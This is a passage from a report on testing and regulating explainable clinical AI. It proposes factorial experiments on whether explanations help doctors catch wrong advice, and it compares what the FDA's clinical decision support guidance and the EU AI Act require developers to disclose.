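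A trial that only compared such a system with ordinary care could show whether patients did better, but not why. Any improvement could come from the statistical model's predictions, the causal model, the rules, or the extra minute that doctors spent thinking while they read the explanation. Two experiments, one with written cases and one with patients, could distinguish between these causes.

### Testing the explanations

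The first experiment would keep the advice fixed and change only the explanation. The explanation could include or omit a feature attribution, a causal explanation and the rules that applied, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. Researchers would assign the versions at random. The effect of the causal explanation is then

average accuracy in the four versions with it − average accuracy in the four versions without it

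and the effects of the attribution and the rules follow in the same way from the same data. Researchers should calculate each effect separately for right and wrong advice, because the skin study shows how an overall average can hide the harm. The eight versions would also reveal combinations that work better or worse than their parts. A rule might make a causal explanation easier to use, for instance, or might just give the doctor too much to read.

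Some of the advice would have to be wrong on purpose, in ways that different explanations ought to expose:

- The software recommends an ordinary ward for an asthmatic because the predicted risk is low. The causal explanation should show that the low risk depends on intensive care.
- A new scanner has raised the predicted risk. The attribution should show the scanner among the inputs.
- A rule about asthma blocks home treatment for someone who had asthma only as a child. Displaying the rule should let the doctor notice.

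If the causal explanation helped doctors catch only the first of the three mistakes, the benefit would come from its content. If it helped equally with all three, the benefit would more likely come from doctors slowing down to read any extra text. Researchers could test this with a dummy explanation of the same length that only repeats the patient's measurements.

Researchers would also have to decide when doctors see the AI's advice. Recording a doctor's decision before showing the advice lets them measure overreliance, but it may change how the doctor thinks. Xu and colleagues found that showing the AI's answer first tended to make people more deferential. Among physicians who saw the language model's explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis and late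 ones barely helped. The safest choice is to test the order the hospital plans to use, or to test both.

It is better to recruit more doctors than to give each doctor more cases. If 40 doctors judged 24 cases each, they would make 960 decisions. If the correlation between decisions by the same doctor is 0.1, those 960 decisions would be equivalent to about 291 independent ones, using the formula from the Bangladesh study. With 80 doctors and 12 cases each, the same number of decisions would be equivalent to about 457 independent ones.

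### Testing the system on patients

Written cases can be used to test whether explanations help doctors catch mistakes, but not to measure what the causal model and the rules contribute by changing the advice itself. A second trial could measure this by randomly assigning hospital wards to use the statistical model alone, the statistical model with rules, the statistical model with a causal model, or all three together. Other wards would use the complete system with its explanations switched off, or continue with ordinary care. Researchers could not ethically give wrong advice on purpose in this trial, so they would have to rely on the mistakes the system really makes.

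Such a trial would have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [ p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. A fall from 10% to 9% would take about 13,500 patients per group, and more than that with whole wards, because patients on the same ward resemble one another.

The effect of the explanations alone would probably be smaller still, since an explanation can help a patient only by changing a decision. Suppose the explanations changed the treatment of 4% of patients and cut those patients' risk of death by 10 percentage points, which would be an impressive result. Overall mortality would fall only from 10% to 9.6%, and the trial would need about 87,000 patients per group. A more realistic trial would measure an outcome that is more common than death and that the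 explanations could plausibly affect. For example, it could measure whether patients received a treatment that an independent panel later judged to be wrong, without knowing which version the ward had used.

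## What must clinical software let a clinician check?

In the United States, software that shows clinicians the basis for its recommendations can sometimes avoid regulation as a medical device. The European Union has no such exception, and most medical AI there will have to meet requirements on transparency and human oversight starting in August 2028.

### The American test

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include much of the software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support from this regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document, lists four criteria, and software is exempt only if it meets all of them:

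1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a continuous stream of measurements.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them.

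The first criterion rules out software that analyzes X-rays, skin photographs or ultrasound images, however well it explains its output. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern.

Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it is a device, and its developer may need the FDA's permission to sell it. A black box can therefore reach doctors after an FDA review. Software that meets all four criteria doesn't need that review, so doctors have to do some of the checking that the FDA would otherwise do, and a misleading explanation could be especially harmful.

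Two of the FDA's examples involve digoxin, a form of digitalis. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin can be exempt. Software that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and recommends an antidote is a device, because it gives a specific instruction in an urgent situation.

### What developers should disclose

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

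- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, why they are relevant and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies
- the relevant facts about each patient, along with anything missing or unexpected in the record

These recommendations are not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in another way.

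In the FDA's examples, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure passes because it names the guideline it uses, shows how the patient matches the guideline's criteria and reports missing information. A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails. Its developers disclose that they trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but doctors still can't tell which facts it takes from the record, whether the training and test data resemble their own patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A third program, which ranks treatments for depression using published studies, fails because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

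### What changed from 2022

The FDA published the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. It replaced a stricter version from 2022, under which software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options was a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, describes this software as potentially exempt. But Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that it still fails the third criterion and that the FDA is only choosing not to regulate it. The guidance supports their reading. The distinction matters to developers because the FDA could change its policy without a change in the law.

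In the 2022 version, the FDA also treated any risk score for a specific disease as a reason to regulate. It has since deleted that statement, and its new examples include a program that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. This is a substantial change for statistical models because they often produce only a risk score.

The list of disclosures is largely unchanged, but the FDA now asks for a "summary of the general approach" and warns against giving doctors too much information. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to help companies that want to protect proprietary algorithms. A shorter explanation may also help a busy doctor, as long as it doesn't leave out something decisive, such as how a hybrid system weighs its rules against its neural network.

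### Urgent decisions

The FDA considers the fourth criterion impossible to meet when a decision is critical and urgent, because the clinician probably won't have time to review anything. The 2022 guidance put this restriction under the third criterion, so moving it changes little in practice. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is still a device. Regardless of what its language model wrote, Delphi would presumably be one too, because it recommends sepsis treatment every four hours.

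The FDA's other concern is automation bias, its term for both overreliance on software and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The FDA states in its guidance that urgency makes this bias worse. Cooley objects that the FDA cites only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. There is newer evidence that people follow wrong advice from AI, including the experiments with skin photographs and radiology cases, but those experiments did not test the effect of time pressure.

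Covington, another law firm, points out that the guidance never defines "time-critical". Software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours is a device, but software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant can avoid regulation. A developer whose model predicts what will happen next week has to guess whether it will be regulated.

### Three explanations of one recommendation

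Suppose the invented hospital's software suggests that a doctor consider hospital care for a stable patient with pneumonia and asthma. The software uses only recorded diagnoses and lists home treatment as the alternative, and the doctor has time to think, so it should meet the first three criteria. The suggestion comes from the written rule about asthma, which we assume a published guideline supports. The statistical model, with asthma as its only input, predicts a 7.5% risk of death, below the average of 10.1%.

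A SHAP chart would show that asthma lowered the prediction by 2.6 percentage points. The doctor could check whether the patient has asthma, and the mammogram example suggests that the FDA wants software to identify influential variables. But the chart explains the risk score, which supports home treatment, while the software recommends the opposite because of the rule. A doctor who saw only the chart could not review the basis for that recommendation. Even if the recommendation had come from the score, the chart would not show which patients the model was trained on or how often it was right.

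The guideline rule is much easier to review. Much as in the kidney example, the screen could show the guideline's name and date, the asthma diagnosis that triggered the rule, and a note that the patient's record contains no information about recent symptoms. A doctor could look up the guideline, ask about symptoms and decide whether the rule applies. A rule distilled from a neural network, like some of Delphi's, isn't based on a guideline, so its developers would have to disclose the data and test results instead.

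A causal account would show that the low score depends on intensive care, which this patient hasn't had. This is the best medical reason for caution, and the doctor can judge whether it is plausible. But nobody can check at the bedside that the risk without intensive care is 30%. The developers would need to supply the evidence for each arrow in the causal graph, the data behind the numbers and the range of uncertainty. Published studies could provide some of this. A graph that an algorithm learned from the hospital's records would be harder to defend, because the FDA repeatedly asks for "well-understood and accepted sources".

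The rule with its source is the most likely of the three to satisfy the fourth criterion on its own, as long as the developers also make the general disclosures. The causal account would also be useful because it gives the doctor a reason for the rule.

This is an interpretation, since the guidance mentions neither SHAP nor causal models. The guidance includes AI in a list of methods that developers might summarise but doesn't explain how a neural network could meet the criteria, so Covington is nearly right to call it silent on AI. The mammogram example doesn't settle the matter either. The FDA concludes that the program's three faults "taken together" prevent independent review, so we can't tell whether a list of influential variables would have been enough to allow it.

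### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI, and its strictest requirements for ordinary products apply to "high-risk" systems. AI medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, says the vast majority of AI medical devices meet this definition. The exceptions include some low-risk devices that manufacturers may certify themselves.

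Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of patients. This could reveal prediction errors for a small group, such as the invented hospital's asthmatics outside intensive care.

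The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A developer could therefore argue that a system without an explanation feature complies as long as doctors can interpret its output in some other way.

Article 14 of the Commission's text requires developers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override it and stop the system. Unlike the FDA's fourth criterion, these duties apply to software that analyzes images or supports urgent decisions.

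### The new dates

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Why the system is high-risk | Example | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its use is on a list in Annex III of the Act | Triage of emergency patients | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| It is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, under Annex I | Most AI medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

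Medical devices therefore have until 2 August 2028. Emergency triage software that is also a medical device could be in both rows. Under the amendment, such software goes through the assessment for devices, but its developers would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

If a developer has sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, hospitals can keep buying that model, and it doesn't have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed significantly.

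The Commission may also narrow the requirements before they apply. By August 2027, it must specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, and it may then limit several of the Act's duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14. Taylor Wessing reports that industry groups had wanted these requirements to apply only through device law. The July amendment rejected that approach, but a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would largely adopt it.

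### A patient's right to an explanation

Article 86, in the Commission's text, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that significantly affect them. It covers only uses listed in Annex III, so a patient doesn't gain this right just because a doctor used an AI medical device. Annex III does include some health care decisions. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces entries for emergency triage and for pricing health insurance, and the European Commission gives the example of software that evaluates eligibility for preventive screening. AlgoSoc argues that the right matters only where European data protection law doesn't already entitle the person to an explanation.

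The patient can ask what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A hospital might answer that the software ranked the patient as less urgent and a nurse agreed after checking the patient's breathing. The article doesn't clearly require the hospital to explain how the software produced the ranking.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the July amendment did not postpone it. But the amendment exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the main duties begin, unless their designs change significantly afterwards. Read literally, that exemption also covers the right to an explanation, so patients may get little use from this right before December 2027.

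### Evidence that neither regime asks for

Neither the FDA's guidance nor these articles of the AI Act require developers to prove that an explanation is faithful. An unfaithful explanation seems to break the rules anyway, because a doctor can't review the basis for a recommendation if the software displays a different one, and because European instructions for use must be "correct". A regulator could detect an unfaithful explanation if developers had to change the stated reason and see whether the output changes, but neither text requires this test.

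They don't require proof that explanations improve decisions either. The FDA wants developers to describe the clinical studies that validated the algorithm or its recommendations, but a model can do well in such studies even if its explanations are useless. The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to do rather than what doctors do with it. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests to find out whether they meet this criterion, but those tests could show that doctors are able to review the basis for a recommendation without showing that they catch more mistakes.

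The AI Act comes closer, because it requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively". But Article 14 sets no measure of effectiveness, and a doctor who is aware of automation bias can still follow wrong advice.

The guidance doesn't cover regulated devices, and the FDA may ask for more when it reviews one. The FDA doesn't review exempt software, so a hospital that wants to know whether the explanations are faithful, or whether they help doctors notice bad advice, will have to ask the developer for evidence or run the tests itself.
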